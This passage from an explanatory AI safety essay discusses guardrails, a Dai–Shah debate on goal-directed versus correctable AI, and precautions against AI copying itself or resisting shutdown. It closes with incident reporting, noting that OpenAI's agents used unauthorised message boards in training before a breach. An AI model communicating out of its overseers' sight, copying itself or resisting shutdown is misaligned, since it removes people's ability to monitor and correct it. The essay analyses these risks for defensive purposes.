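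This is a strong objection to relying on non-agentic AI alone, but it doesn't show that such AI is useless for defence. Guarding against another AI doesn't always require a plan as ambitious as the attacker's. For example, a guardrail can decide whether to let an agent send a file by estimating whether sending it is dangerous. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman similarly hoped that short-term tools would help people defend themselves. But a guardrail can block only the agents that somebody has connected to it, and Bengio and colleagues say that it must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. An attacker with a stronger system and no guardrail would have to be stopped in some other way, perhaps by ordinary computer security or the police.

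### Equally unpromising?

Wei Dai asked whether Shah was actually more hopeful about AI without goals, or just equally pessimistic about both. Dai himself was about equally pessimistic, because he thought goal-directed AI had three advantages that would be hard to reproduce:

- Researchers already have a body of theory about goal-directed agents, which might one day let them prove things about safety.
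- Pursuing a goal efficiently comes naturally to such agents. The alternatives have to be made both safe and efficient, and competition may push them back towards goals.
- An AI with the right goal could avoid the failings of the people in charge. Most of the alternatives keep people involved, so those people could be corrupted or manipulated, or fail to cooperate.

Shah mostly agreed that these were advantages but remained more optimistic about the alternatives. He thought an adequate solution without a formal theory would very likely be good enough, and doubted there was time for more. Dai answered that theory also helps people think clearly before they can prove anything, and that he found it very confusing to reason about AI that accepts correction. Shah strongly agreed and called this the biggest downside of trying to build AI without goals. The 2026 safety argument for the Scientist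 AI is an attempt to supply some of the missing theory, although its assumptions still need testing.

They disagreed longest about the third advantage. Shah pointed out that the right goal would have to come from people, so it would presumably have people's failings. Dai suggested that the AI could aim for what idealised people would want, or use some reliable method for answering philosophical questions. Shah asked why real people couldn't tell an AI without goals to do the same. Dai accepted this for the philosophical method but not for the idealised people, because real people might be corrupted before the AI could work out what better versions of them would want. An AI that already had this as its goal would keep pursuing it even if they were. Shah conceded that this could be a real advantage.

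It would be dangerous to rely on an AI that keeps pursuing its goal whatever corrupted people tell it, because it would also keep going if its developers got the goal wrong. Dai's argument is a good reason not to assume that human control is safe by itself. But while nobody knows how to give an AI a particular goal, a system that people can correct seems the better choice, since it lets them fix their mistakes. Shah has since said that he certainly doesn't believe the best way to align AI is to avoid goal-directedness.

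### Measures that help whichever argument is right

Some precautions are useful whether the danger comes from an AI's goals, a user's goals or a fault:

| Measure | If AI has dangerous goals | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the files that contain a model | Makes it harder for the AI to copy itself elsewhere | Makes it harder for criminals or spies to steal it |
| Isolating AI systems during tests | Limits what a hostile system can reach | Limits the damage from faults and from overeager agents |
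| An off switch outside the AI's control | Works even if the AI resists | Lets people stop a faulty system quickly |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Removes one way for the AI to harm people | Removes the same option for terrorists |
| Reporting incidents | May reveal hostile goals early | Reveals misuse and common faults |

Such measures are also a hedge against misjudging the risk from goal-directed AI. The earlier starting point was an 8 percent risk from goal-directed AI and a 4 percent risk from everything else, which makes 12 percent if, for simplicity, we add them. A measure that removes a quarter of the first risk lowers the total by 2 percentage points, while one that removes a fifth of both lowers it by 2.4. If the risk from goal-directed AI is only 4 percent, the reductions are 1 point and 1.6 points. The first measure matches the second only if that risk is as high as 16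 percent, when both lower the total by 4 points.

Some precautions against one danger can make another worse. Making AI more obedient reduces the danger that it will resist people but may help a dictator who owns it. Tight security can have a similar drawback if it leaves a few companies or officials in sole control of the best systems and outsiders can't see how they use them. Security therefore works better when combined with rules that let outsiders inspect those systems.

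California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attack on Hugging Face was over in about two days, so a report on that schedule would have come too late to stop it. Reports are more useful for warning other developers about the next attack, particularly if they include near misses, such as the unauthorised message boards that OpenAI's agents had used in training before the breach. Developers can report near misses only if they monitor for them during training as well as after release. They also need to keep records, including transcripts like those METR lacked for the week after the breach, and let outside investigators read them.
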